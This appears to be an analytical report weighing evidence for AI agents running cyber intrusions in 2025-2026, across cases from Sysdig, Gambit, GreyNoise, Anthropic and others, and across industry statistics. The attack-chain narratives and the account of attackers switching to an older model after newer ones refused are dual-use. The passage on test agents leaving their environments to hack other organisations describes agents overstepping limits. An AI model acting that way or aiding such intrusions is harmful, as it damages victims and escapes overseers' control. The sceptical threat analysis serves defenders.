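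Check Point Research wrote that attackers had used DeepSeek and Claude together "to compromise FortiGate devices worldwide". But the attackers got into the devices with reused passwords, and the best-documented use of the two models came afterwards, in planning how to move through the networks. Check Point listed the campaign under "AI as a live attack operator". Amazon, however, titled its discussion of AI's role "AI as a force multiplier", the same phrase Check Point had used for the period before AI became an operator.

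### The database that Sysdig saw an attacker copy

On 10 May 2026, Sysdig, a company that sells security monitoring for cloud systems, recorded an attack that passed through four systems in a little over an hour. In *AI agent at the wheel*, Clark (2026), the company's director of threat research, called it the first intrusion Sysdig had captured that was driven by an AI agent. Clark did not identify the attacker or the model.

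The attacker got in through a known flaw in marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a web browser. They found two keys to a cloud account on the machine running marimo. One of these opened a store of secrets that held a key for logging in to a gateway server. The attacker then reached an internal database through the gateway.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:23:44 | Attacker connects to the marimo machine |
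| 18:24:14 | Search for passwords and keys begins |
| About 18:38 | Attacker's session on the machine ends |
| 19:26:31 | First use of a stolen key in the cloud account |
| 19:26:52 | First request for the gateway server's key |
| 19:30:30 | First login to the gateway server |
| 19:32:23 | Last recorded action, a request for six database tables |

Clark did not say when the first session ended, but wrote that the attacker first used a stolen cloud key 48 minutes later, which puts the end of the session at about 18:38.

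The attack lasted almost 69 minutes from the first connection to the last action, or about 21 minutes without the 48-minute pause. These times do not support the claim, which Check Point repeated, that it took less than an hour. Clark also said four minutes passed between the search for passwords and the first use of a cloud key, which does not match the timeline either. He may have meant the gap between the request for the gateway key and the first login there, which was just under four minutes.

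These errors don't change the basic story, but the pause affects how much of the attack an agent could have run. Clark thought the attacker might have been moving the stolen keys from one set of tools to another during the pause. If a person did that, the attack stopped until somebody came back to it. The attacker also used the stolen cloud keys in a way Sysdig had seen in earlier attacks through the same flaw, so an ordinary script could have handled much of the first part of the attack.

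Clark's evidence for an agent comes mostly from the last 113 seconds, when the attacker opened eight short sessions on the gateway server. He accepted that speed alone proved nothing, since somebody could have written the commands beforehand. He gave four reasons for believing that something was composing them during the attack.

The first was the choice of tables. The attacker requested a list of the database's tables, then one called "credential" eight seconds later, and then six at once, including "credential" again. The names resembled those used by Langflow, a program for building AI applications, though Langflow has no "credential" table. Nothing on the gateway server showed what the database was for. Clark concluded that an agent had guessed the names from its general knowledge of such software.

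But the attacker had just asked for the list, which should have included the table's name if the table existed, so there was no need to guess. The sequence is still evidence against a fixed script, because a script author who had never seen this database would have had little reason to include that combination of names. It fits an agent that read the list and chose from it, but a person could have done the same.

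Clark's second reason was a comment in Chinese among the commands, which translates as "See what else we can do". Language models often write such notes before a block of code, but people do too, and a comment can remain in a script long after someone wrote it. Clark argued that a person could not have typed it while sending commands from six internet addresses at intervals of less than a second. But in the same passage he put the pace at one block of commands every ten seconds, and the five blocks whose times he published came 8 to 22 seconds apart. A person could paste prepared text at that speed, and the relay service that supplied the changing addresses could have switched them no matter who was typing.

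The third reason was the form of the commands, which put markers between results, cut long outputs short and discarded error messages. This suits a language model, which has to read all the output and can only take in a limited amount. Clark admitted that any one of these habits could appear in a well-written human script, but thought the combination pointed to AI. It suggests that a model wrote the commands, but not that it wrote them during the attack.

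The last reason was that the attacker kept using information from earlier steps. A password from a file on the gateway server appeared in a database request 13 seconds later, and the attacker picked a secret from the cloud store about 20 seconds after listing its contents. Clark acknowledged that a script could also do this if its author had included code to extract the right values.

An agent is the most likely explanation for the final two minutes because it accounts for all of this evidence, while the alternatives fit less well. A person working alone would have had to read the results and prepare the last request, with its six queries, in 22 seconds. That is possible with some text ready to paste, but it would be hard to keep up across eight sessions. Someone passing messages between the server and a chatbot would have been even slower. An AI-written script could explain the comment,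 the format and the reuse of passwords, but not easily the choice of tables.

It remains an inference, because Sysdig had neither an AI company's logs nor the attacker's files. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a notice issued on 5 December, separately lists signs of agent-run attacks: faster decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and the use of newly discovered passwords. Sysdig's case shows the first and third. Clark wrote that an agent works out what to try next when something unexpected happens, but none of the commands he published shows a failure followed by a corrected attempt. Such an example would have been stronger evidence than the format of the commands.

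The 113 seconds are less than 3% of the attack's length. If the agent also ran the cloud stage, which started at 19:26:31, its share rises to about 9%. Nobody knows what the human attacker did the rest of the time, or whether a person chose the target, told the agent to look for databases or approved any step.

Clark reported that the attacker took the database's full contents. The last request covered six named tables, so his report is accurate only if the database had no other tables. He did not name a victim or say whether the machines belonged to a real company. Security firms often set up decoys to record attackers, and if these were decoys, the attacker may have stolen nothing of value.

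Sysdig's recording of the commands revealed this case, rather than an attacker's mistake or an AI company's monitoring. The case is a second exception, after GTG-1002, to Check Point's statement that attackers' mistakes revealed AI's role in all the cases in its chapter. It also shows that monitoring attacked systems can reveal an agent, or at least give good reason to suspect one.

Security Magazine reported that AI had driven the attack entirely. Clark's claim covered only what happened after the break-in, and in his comments to the magazine he attributed every step to "the attacker". In his article he wrote, "We are watching attackers replace their scripts with AI", and denied that AI was replacing the attackers. Check Point cited the case as a sign that AI "now makes real-time operational decisions". The AI's choice of tables supports that, but it was a small decision in an attack whose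 purpose a person had probably set.

Clark described Sysdig's second example, an attack on 29 May through the same marimo flaw, in *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*. This time an agent broke out of the container, the sealed-off part of the computer where the program was running, and obtained passwords for the system that manages such containers. A second case makes it less likely that Sysdig misread a single odd recording, but Sysdig interpreted both cases itself.

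### Bissa Scanner

The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026), published on 22 April, describes an operation that broke into websites in bulk to steal the passwords and keys stored on them. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* names the analysts as Zach Stanford, a security researcher at Microsoft, and Renzon Cruz of Unit 42. They based their analysis on an exposed server that held more than 13,000 files. The operation had been running since at least September 2025.

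The DFIR Report attributed it to one person, who used the name "Dr. Tube" on the messaging service Telegram. The scanner sent its alerts to a private Telegram chat whose only members were an automated account and this person's account. That is good evidence of a single user account, though more than one person could have used it.

The scanner itself was conventional software. It took lists of websites, tested each one for a known flaw called React2Shell, and broke in where it could. It then searched for the settings files where developers keep passwords and keys. For each victim, it sent "Dr. Tube" a one-line summary of what it had found and how much control it had gained, so that one person could sort through hundreds of break-ins on a phone.

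Transcripts on the server show "Dr. Tube" using Claude Code on the scanner's code to understand how the program handed out targets, find out why it had missed some, review test results and write documentation good enough to rebuild parts of the system. The server also ran the assistant OpenClaw, which used one of Anthropic's Claude models and had its own Telegram account. None of the published examples shows either tool choosing a website and breaking into it.

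The evidence that AI helped to sort the stolen material is thinner. The DFIR Report said that what it called an AI-enabled workflow made this sorting more efficient, and Check Point listed the selection of valuable access among the AI's tasks. But the specific examples from the transcripts concern code. When The DFIR Report explained how the victims were ranked, it said the human attacker reviewed the break-ins and concentrated on finance, cryptocurrency and retail companies. AI may have suggested a ranking, but no published transcript shows it doing so.

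In May, Check Point Research noted that nobody had documented any attempt to get round Claude's safety rules in this case. This may be because most of the requests looked like ordinary programming. A user can ask why a program skips some items on a list without mentioning what it does to the others. However, Claude did read the scanner's code, and the code's purpose should have been easier to recognise than that of any single question.

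The scanner tested millions of websites and broke into more than 900, a success rate of less than one in a thousand. Because software did the testing, each failure took almost no effort. Between 10 and 21 April alone, the scanner uploaded more than 30,000 differently named settings files to an online archive. The archive contained over 65,000 entries in total because the scanner had uploaded many files more than once. Keys for AI services were the largest category of stolen passwords and keys.

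The server also contained much more sensitive data from a few companies. Files from a tax advisory firm included bank details, tax records and social security numbers, and the analysts found direct evidence that the scanner had broken into the firm. They also found payment records from a digital-currency company and payroll data from a third business, but could not establish how the attacker got into either. The scanner may have played no part in those two thefts, so they are not good evidence of what AI contributed.

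Stanford and Cruz could describe all this because "Dr. Tube" had left the server open to the internet. The DFIR Report withheld the server's address because of the data on it, but published related web addresses and Telegram account names. It also brought in law enforcement and notified the main victims.

### Which of the three had AI as an operator

The AI performed the largest share of the live intrusion in Sysdig's case and the smallest in the Bissa Scanner case. "Operator" here has Check Point's meaning.

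| Case | AI's part in the live intrusion | Does "operator" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sysdig | Probably chose and ran the steps on the gateway server and in the database | Yes, for the final stage |
| 2. FortiGate | Planned moves inside networks and had permission to run hacking tools | Only where Claude used that permission |
| 3. Bissa Scanner | No break-in by AI documented; it maintained the software that broke in | No |

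Ranking the cases by size reverses the order. Bissa Scanner broke into more than 900 companies and the FortiGate attacker into more than 600 devices, while Sysdig recorded a single intrusion through a chain of four systems. Ordinary software made the two large cases possible at that scale, since trying the same flaw or list of passwords on thousands of machines requires no judgement. AI was more useful once the attacker was inside an unfamiliar network.

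The FortiGate campaign is the hardest of the three to classify. If Claude's saved task results show that it ran hacking tools at length inside victims' networks, the campaign is a stronger example of an AI-operated attack than the two minutes Sysdig reported. If the results contain only plans and code, a person operated the attack by following those plans, and only one of Check Point's three cases is a clear example.

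## Intrusions reported from August to November 2026

In the four months after Check Point's July report, security firms published many new accounts of intrusions involving AI. The best evidence for the report's claim that AI now operates cyberattacks comes from a campaign against online retailers, in which a person typed short orders and AI agents found their own ways into companies. The evidence is weakest for a campaign against Check Point's own products, because it consists largely of one research firm's suspicion that AI was involved.

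### The ransomware group that used Cursor

On 27 August, Gambit Security reported that a Russian-speaking ransomware group called Aurora, also spelled Aur0ra, had used the AI agent in Cursor, a coding tool owned by SpaceX, inside its victims' networks. The agent works much like Claude Code. Gambit had found a server the group had left open to the internet. The server contained 28 chat sessions between the hackers and the agent, dated 8 April to 21 May, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*.

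OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* notes that the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gambit learned of the attacks because the group was careless, though Anthropic or Cursor's maker might have noticed them in their own records. Anthropic caught other attackers in this period, and its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse it disrupted up to August.

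The attackers first gave the agent a password or another existing route into the network, according to The Hacker News' *Aurora Ransomware Operators Use Cursor AI in Attacks Against 10 Targets* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* reports that the agent then scanned the network, installed VPN software and attacked the digital certificates that computers use to prove their identity, though it did not always reach its goal. Markovic (2026), in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work*, described the group's agents working their way towards the administrator accounts that control a whole network.

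AI was therefore doing hands-on work during the attacks and choosing at least some of the steps, but a person stayed involved. OODA Loop compared the recovered material to "a junior intruder working a shift with a senior engineer on call", with the AI as the engineer. People also handled the end of the attack. The security firm CloudSEK examined an exposed directory belonging to an Aurora affiliate and, in *Caught in 4K*, described seeing the panel where the operator and a victim agreed on a payment.

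The number of victims depends on who was counting and what they counted. UltraViolet Cyber's *Threat Advisory* (2026) brings together several of the figures:

| What the figure covers | Number | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Companies confirmed as breached | At least 7 | Reuters |
| Organisations where the group used Cursor's agent | 10 | Gambit |
| Further victims, linked with medium confidence | 8 | Gambit |
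| Organisations one affiliate attacked from April to July | More than 20 | CloudSEK |
| Those where the affiliate gained control of user accounts across the network | 17 | CloudSEK |
| Those named on Aurora's leak site | 4 | CloudSEK |

The CloudSEK and Gambit figures can't be added together because some victims may be on both lists. Both firms studied the same ransomware in overlapping months, although UltraViolet Cyber called Gambit's ten targets "additional" to CloudSEK's. Gambit's ten are the only targets where Cursor's agent was clearly at work.

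### "Agentic ransomware" in Check Point's September digest

On 17 September, Check Point announced its digest for July and August, which made a stronger claim than the July report. The Japanese version of the announcement, *チェック・ポイント・リサーチ、AI脅威動向レポートを発表 サイバー脅威はAIをめぐり新たな段階へ* (2026), describes the company's first confirmed case of "agentic ransomware", called JADEPUFFER, in which an AI model carried out the whole extortion operation after a person launched it.

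If that is right, JADEPUFFER was more autonomous than GTG-1002's campaign, which needed human approvals. The AI would have chosen its steps during the attack and done the work of several ransomware specialists. But the announcement doesn't identify the attacker, victim or model, or give the number of commands. "Launched" could mean that a person picked the victim and set the ransom beforehand, or only that someone started a program.

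The announcement also does not make clear who discovered the case. Check Point wrote that its researchers had confirmed it, but all five cases in the July report's section on live attacks had come from others. The underlying evidence for JADEPUFFER is not yet available, and the claim has little detail to support it. The announcement says criminals also use AI as a selling point when advertising their services, which is a reason for caution about their own accounts of automation.

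In Check Point's second ransomware example, affiliates used an AI coding assistant to support attacks on at least six organisations. This is probably a case that Gambit published in August. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* says that a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code in six intrusions in late June, including one at an Australian energy utility. Gambit suspected that the attacker was an affiliate of The Gentlemen, according to *Ransomware Affiliate Used Claude Code to Plan Intrusions Across Six Orgs* (2026), a blog post by Hyrax, which sells controls for coding agents.

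Check Point's July account of The Gentlemen's internal chats contained no example of a model running commands in a victim's network, but Gambit found one. Claude wrote commands, read the output and errors, and refined them until it reached each objective. When the attacker did not know which of a victim's databases mattered most, Claude ranked them. It also accidentally disabled a firewall while changing its settings.

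This is stronger evidence than the chats for Check Point's statement that hands-on use of AI had spread to ordinary criminals. The attacker still supplied the access and the objectives, while Claude chose the steps.

Another group of ransomware affiliates kept people more closely involved. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes AI workflows that needed human approval. The affiliates used them to break into internet-facing systems and steal data, and targeted an estimated 62 organisations. As in GTG-1002's campaign, the attackers kept control of the important steps while AI did the hands-on work.

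### Agents that found their own way into online retailers

On 22 September, Gambit published the strongest evidence so far for Check Point's claim. A financially motivated attacker who typed instructions in Chinese had been running AI agents against hundreds of online retailers since July. In *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, Sela (2026) reconstructed the campaign from a server where the attacker kept tools and stolen data. Between 10 and 15 September, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees.

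The attacker used three open-source harnesses, programs that connect a model to tools and keep it working towards a goal:

- Strix looked for weaknesses. In late August it ran 146 times against 138 machines, for a total of 633 hours. The runs overlapped so much that they took only 195 hours by the clock.
- Cairn carried out the attacks. It received a company's web addresses and an objective, such as administrator access, then worked for hours until it succeeded, ran out of time or was stopped.
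- Hermes was the attacker's control desk, used to launch jobs, give directions and do some of the hacking.

Cairn chose its route during each attack, and the routes mostly differed from victim to victim. In one completed project, it took about ten linked steps to get from a login page, through a shared drive, to the separate server that ran the company's blog. Nobody could have scripted the route through the shared drive in advance. This is clear evidence of AI choosing steps during an attack, whereas Sysdig's two minutes of recorded commands were only weak evidence of it.

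The retail attacker typed 1,951 instructions to Hermes in 260 sessions, an average of about 7.5 per session, compared with 32 in the Mexican government breach. Most were brief orders to start working from a vulnerability report, try a general next step or use the access gained. Sometimes the attacker asked the agent whether a report offered anything worth pursuing. But the attacker also checked that the code for stealing card details would not attract attention, and told the agent to remove traces.

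Sela called the attacks "almost entirely unattended", which is a fair description of an individual attack, but the attacker was busy across all of them. If the instructions were spread over the seven weeks for which Gambit estimated the costs, the attacker gave about 40 a day, nearly twice as many as in the Mexican breach. The agents allowed one person to manage attacks on far more victims.

They also made the attacks cheap. Gambit estimated that the attacker spent $12,000 to $18,000 on AI models over those seven weeks. In the attacker's own review of 101 completed scans, the average cost was $25.46 per company targeted. At that price, with about one known success for every four projects, each successful break-in would have cost about $100.

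Gambit found at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies, and the attacker had put card-stealing code on five companies' websites. In one case, the agent's clean-up routine destroyed the victim's data.

Some of the evidence comes from the agents' own reports, which can be wrong, as GTG-1002's operators discovered. Sela checked the reports against the stolen data on the server and malicious code still on victims' websites, and found that the parts he could check were accurate. The attacker had deleted 57 of the 105 September projects, so Gambit could study only the other 48 in detail.

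Hermes used Claude Opus 4.6 after newer models refused the attacker's requests. Anthropic had cited the safeguards in Opus 4.6 after the Mexican breach, but by September an attacker was using it as a fallback. Cairn, which did most of the breaking in, used a DeepSeek model, so any one AI company's records would have covered only part of the campaign.

### Hundreds of agents against one printing program

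GreyNoise, a security firm that attracts attackers to sensors across the internet, described a larger but shallower campaign in *Agents Gone Wild*. On 31 August, an attacker who probably spoke Russian used AI to write attack code for two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages printers. The attacker tested the code on a private copy of the software and broke into the first real victim less than four hours after starting from an empty workspace.

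Hundreds of agents then compromised at least 440 PaperCut installations. GreyNoise traced the installations to 395 organisations in 48 countries, many of them schools and universities. The agents ran on OpenAI's Codex harness but used a DeepSeek model.

At its peak, the campaign compromised at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. An ordinary script could have done the same, so the agents' work after the break-ins is better evidence of AI making decisions. At an American high school, the attacker went from first access to full control of the network in seven minutes.

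But the attacker gained such control at only 12 organisations, or about 3% of those identified. At some of them, days passed between the break-in and the next stage. GreyNoise attributed these delays to the attacker's inaction. Once the next stage began, it never took longer than 144 minutes. It seems the agents could finish quickly but waited for somebody to tell them to continue.

The agents also broke the attacker's rule to avoid 28 listed countries, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. By GreyNoise's country figures, 20 of the 440 compromised installations were in listed countries, nine of them in South Africa. GreyNoise did not know why. The agents may have ignored the list, or a faulty lookup, which could happen with any program, may have put some addresses in the wrong country.

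### Two groups in Latin America

In September, Unit 42 described two groups of intrusions in which AI's part was probably smaller. The first hit a transport organisation in Mexico, as well as federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The second targeted Brazil's financial sector, using emails about jobs to get in. Unit 42 did not give a total number of victims for either. It discussed the first group alongside the earlier Mexican breach, but did not say outright that the same attacker was responsible.

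During an intrusion in April, Unit 42 watched the first group struggle to copy password files. The attackers ran a series of numbered scripts, each correcting problems in the last, which Unit 42 considered typical of someone using a language model. Unit 42 then traced the attackers' server and found NextChat, a web page for chatting with several AI models. It concluded that a model had written the scripts that worked around the failures.

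In the Brazilian case, the evidence consisted mainly of file names. An exposed directory held hundreds of scripts, some labelled "output" and others labelled with adjectives such as "creative" and "careful". The attackers also tried to install nine versions of the same tool within two hours. AI could have rewritten the tool that quickly, but the attackers may instead have been trying copies they already had, since researchers had found different versions in earlier campaigns.

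Both inferences are reasonable, but they suggest that the attackers used AI to write tools and get advice. A person can use NextChat without letting a model run anything on a victim's machine. Unit 42 wrote that the unsecured server had left the attackers' prompt history visible, and publishing some of it would have provided much better evidence than file names. Unit 42 described AI as a "force multiplier" for the Brazilian group, the term Check Point considered out of date by July.

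### The campaign against Check Point's own servers

Companies use Check Point's Security Management Servers to control their Check Point firewalls. On 23 November, GreyNoise reported that an unidentified attacker it calls GT13 had compromised 24 of these servers, belonging to at least 22 organisations in 17 countries. The victims included banks, energy companies and government bodies. GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain’t one* says the attacker copied firewall settings and security certificates, and switched off protection rules in at least one network.

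GreyNoise saw this through a hijacked file server that the attacker used as a relay. Its report includes internet addresses and domain names that other firms can use to look for the same attacker. Check Point confirmed that the attacker had used a flaw the company disclosed in July, according to ThreatRoundup's *GT13 Spent Weeks Inside Check Point Firewall Managers at 22 Orgs*. GreyNoise could not determine when the attacker first entered the servers, so some of the break-ins may have happened before the victims could fix the flaw.

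The evidence that AI was involved comes from GreyNoise and is much weaker than the evidence of the intrusions. GreyNoise said it believed the attacker had used language models and agents to scan, break in, write tools and manage compromised machines. It based this on the amount of automation and some strange behaviour, but named no model and published no prompts or transcripts.

On 5 October, the attacker gave themselves a way to log in to the relay directly. Two weeks later, they broke in again by the original, more complicated method instead of logging in. GreyNoise suggested that several agents might have been working without sharing what they knew, but two members of a human team who had not spoken to each other could have made the same mistake.

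The automation is just as ambiguous. The attacker sent the same task to all 24 servers in order of their internet addresses, which needs only a simple loop. The task failed on every server, and GreyNoise saw no second attempt, although an agent would normally read the error and try something else. However, a new attempt could have come from another part of the attacker's system that GreyNoise could not see.

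GreyNoise also observed a person typing. The activity stopped for about seven hours a day and for one hour in between, which would fit a long working day with a lunch break in East or Southeast Asia. GreyNoise gave this timing little weight, since attackers can work unusual hours. More importantly, it introduced its belief about AI with the phrase "like most modern attacks", which assumes the trend that the case might otherwise help prove.

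Jones (2026) credited GreyNoise for the findings, but the headline, *AI-enabled campaign targets Check Point Security Management servers*, stated as fact GreyNoise's belief that AI enabled the campaign. The findings show that someone compromised Check Point Security Management servers on a large scale. AI may well have written some of the attacker's 30 or more scripts, but nothing GreyNoise published shows a model choosing a step inside a victim's network.

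### Intrusions with no human attacker, and the Binance theft

OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents left their test environments and hacked other organisations' systems. People had set up the tests, but no human attacker directed the intrusions, and the agents chose the steps that took them into those systems. In OpenAI's case, which led to the breach of Hugging Face, researchers later reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions, according to Check Point. These incidents are better evidence of what agents can do alone than of how criminals use them.

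Thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. The Record reported that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation found that the thieves had spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool that belonged to the company. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the hijacked tool was the only new element, because the other steps needed no AI. The theft differs from the attacks in Check Point's July claim, in which attackers bring their own AI.

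## How common AI-run intrusions are

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of intrusions that AI runs. The broader studies from 2026 suggest this share was small in 2025 and has grown since, but most measured something else, such as what banned users asked an AI model to do or how intruders got in.

### What attackers asked Claude to do

The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic summarized what each account's user had done and matched the actions to techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. Developing malware was the most common use, and moving between machines was one of the rarest.

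| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files and code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a machine | 56% |
| Weakening a victim's defences | 55% |
| Moving between machines in a network | 6.5% |

The last row is the best sign of AI at work inside a network, but 6.5% is not the share of attacks that AI ran. The American telecoms company Verizon used eleven months of the same data in its annual Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). The *2026 DBIR* (2026) explains that the analysis counted people who had Claude write code for a technique together with people who had Claude carry it out. Someone who asked for a script and ran it by hand would look the same as someone whose agent carried out the technique.

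Four in five accounts misused Claude Code, so most of these attackers had an agent available. They seem to have used it mainly to write software, as other programmers do.

Check Point cites this analysis as evidence of a shift towards work done after attackers enter a network, but the shift was small. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to list a network's user accounts rose by 8.9%, and its use to automate copying data out of a network rose by 6.2%. Its use for developing attack tools fell by 12%, and its use for deceptive messages fell by 8.6%. Guru and colleagues called the change "subtle" and wrote that the concentration on the early stages of attacks had remained stable all year.

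The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. The rating combines the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. Anthropic acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the rise, and most of the shift was from low risk to medium. Verizon, which described the rating somewhat differently, reported that fewer than 1% of 793 attackers were in the high or critical categories.

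These percentages cover only the 832 accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to map their techniques, not everyone who misuses Claude or attackers in general. Anthropic did not say how many other accounts it had banned. Counting accounts is also different from counting intrusions, because GTG-1002 used many accounts for one campaign, and other users may never have attacked anyone.

### Anthropic's September cases

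Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives a very different impression. It covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The chapter on hacking is titled "From assistant to orchestrator", which is close to the phrase Check Point used two months earlier. In most of the operations the chapter describes, AI carried out or coordinated attacks.

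In one case, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, a single French-speaking activist used agents against 42 organisations, including political parties and news media, and got into at least 14. A Russian espionage group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they didn't.

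Autonomy varied widely. Some attackers used Claude only as a programming assistant. The Russian group had it run commands inside victims' networks, but people chose each target. In the most autonomous cases, groups of agents attacked several victims at once for hours or days with little supervision, though people usually still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. More autonomy did not always mean more damage, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

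The word "majority" applies only to these cases. The hacking chapter profiles six groups, so a majority could mean four. Anthropic said the cases "aren't typical misuse" but are the most notable and novel it had found, so they can't be used to estimate how common AI-run intrusions are.

Anthropic also made the broader claim that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". The cases support this, as they include state spies, criminals and an activist, but they don't show how many attackers of each kind have adopted the method.

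Anthropic's two reports cover periods that overlap by only about four months, so some of the difference between the reports may reflect real growth after March 2026, when the 832-account study ended. But the choice of cases could explain all of it.

### What investigators saw in breaches

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm. Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI", and attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures.

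That statement is about causes and leaves open who or what carried out the intrusions. For example, the Mexican government breach resulted from ordinary weaknesses, but Claude ran thousands of commands in it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) breaks intrusions down by how the attacker got in, with software flaws at 32% and deceptive phone calls at 11%, but gives no percentage for AI. It mentions a password-stealing program that looked for AI tools installed on a victim's machine and used them to search for configuration files.

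Mandiant's figures also show why speed is a poor measure of AI use. In 2022, criminals who broke into a network took a median of more than eight hours to hand it over to a second group. In 2025, the median was 22 seconds. Kutscher said this was because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, an explanation that does not involve AI.

Verizon used data on more than 22,000 breaches to test whether attackers' use of AI was changing the outcomes of attacks. Phishing (deceptive messages) made up 44% of the break-in techniques that attackers had worked on with Claude, and exploiting software flaws made up 32%. If AI made phishing much more effective, phishing should have accounted for a growing share of breaches. Its share had barely changed in several years, so Verizon inferred that AI was probably not raising attackers' success rate at the organisations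 in its data.

The test is useful but not conclusive, because phishing's share could stay level while the number of successful phishing attacks rose, as long as other routes grew just as fast. The share of breaches that involved software flaws grew from 18% to 32%. AI may have contributed, but Verizon had no way to separate its effect from everything else that changed.

Verizon also checked whether attackers were using AI for unusual methods. The median technique in Anthropic's data already had 55 known hacking tools that could perform it. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques observed had one such tool or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly automating and scaling up methods defenders knew, but joked that this might be out of date by publication.

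Verizon's breach data came from 2025, before the latest models, according to its press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026). AI has cut the time attacks take from months to hours, according to the same press release. Verizon found that 31% of all breaches began with a software flaw, whether or not AI was involved. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* misreported this figure in its headline, which stated that AI had helped hackers exploit flaws in 31% of recent breaches.

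### Sophos and Google on how attackers are adopting AI

*AI Security 2026*, a report by the security firm Sophos dated six days after Check Point's, gives the clearest account of gradual adoption. It draws on thousands of investigations a year, malware analysis, criminal forums and data from more than 625,000 customers. Sophos found that AI was speeding up familiar attacks and that fully autonomous campaigns remained "unconfirmed at scale". It called GTG-1002's campaign "anomalous".

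On the forums, Sophos saw criminals buying access to AI models and one recruiter looking for a prompt engineer. Other users dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work. Sophos cited two other firms with a similar view. GuidePoint considered fears of fully autonomous ransomware overstated, and Recorded Future placed most AI malware in the first three levels (experimenting to optimising) of its maturity scale.

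Sophos gave no percentage for attacks that used AI, and its strongest example shows why one would be hard to calculate. In May 2026, its analysts found an unauthorised device in a customer's network. About a dozen AI agents on the device were writing malware and testing it against security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and cut weeks of work to days. The attacker later stole data and deployed ransomware.

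Sophos found no sign of AI inside the malware that the attacker deployed. It knew about the agents only because the attacker had left the agents' workspace on a device that Sophos could examine. Anyone investigating a later victim might have mistaken the attack for ordinary ransomware. Sophos concluded that AI-assisted attacks were probably more common than any security company could prove.

How investigators classify cases also affects how rare AI-run intrusions seem. Sophos distinguishes attacks in which a person uses something AI has made, attacks in which software consults a model while running, and attacks in which AI acts on a goal set by a person. It used the Mexican breach as its example of the first category because the attacker generated scripts with Claude Code and GPT. That description leaves out the 5,317 commands that AI ran. Check Point used the same breach as its main evidence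 that AI now operates attacks. By Check Point's standard, Sophos would have counted at least one more AI-run attack besides GTG-1002's.

Google described faster change but also gave no figures for how often AI-run intrusions happen. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers had become more productive at research, deception and writing malware in the last quarter of 2025. By May, Google was describing "industrial-scale" use of AI and a shift towards agents, based on Mandiant's investigations, misuse of its Gemini models and its own research. For example, a suspected Chinese group had used the agent tools Hexstrike and Strix against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security platform, though Google did not say whether the group got in.

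In the same May report, Google wrote that attackers mostly used language models for research and solving technical problems, as other people do. Both statements can be true, because attackers can use AI on a huge scale while only a few of them let it run an intrusion.

### Does AI run attacks or speed them up?

Check Point argued in July that AI now runs attacks, and Anthropic took much the same position in September. Sophos and Verizon held that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks. Mandiant's view was closer to theirs, at least for 2025. Google saw the use of agents spreading but considered research the most common use of AI.

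Much of the disagreement is a difference of emphasis. Sophos and Verizon asked whether the methods were new, while Check Point asked whether people or AI carried out the attacks. An AI agent that breaks in with a stolen password, for example, does the hands-on work itself but uses a very old method. Anthropic wrote that the attacks in its September report relied on familiar methods but that the attackers had handed much of the labour to AI.

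Sophos and Anthropic disagree over how unusual GTG-1002's campaign was. Sophos called it "anomalous" in July, while Anthropic wrote in September that the campaign's methods had spread. The cases published since August support Anthropic's view, especially the attacks on online retailers, in which agents worked for hours on routes that nobody had planned. Sophos's description now looks out of date. But dozens of victims in a few campaigns are too few to show that AI runs a large share of all intrusions.

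The number of reports on each side is also a poor guide to how common AI-run intrusions are, because several share evidence. Verizon's figures on AI use come from Anthropic, and Google relies partly on Mandiant's investigations.

### Why every sample is skewed

AI companies see only their own customers. Everyone in their records uses AI, so readers who treat the records as representative of all attackers will overestimate AI's importance. Each company's records also undercount AI-run intrusions, because they omit attackers who use another company's model or run one privately.

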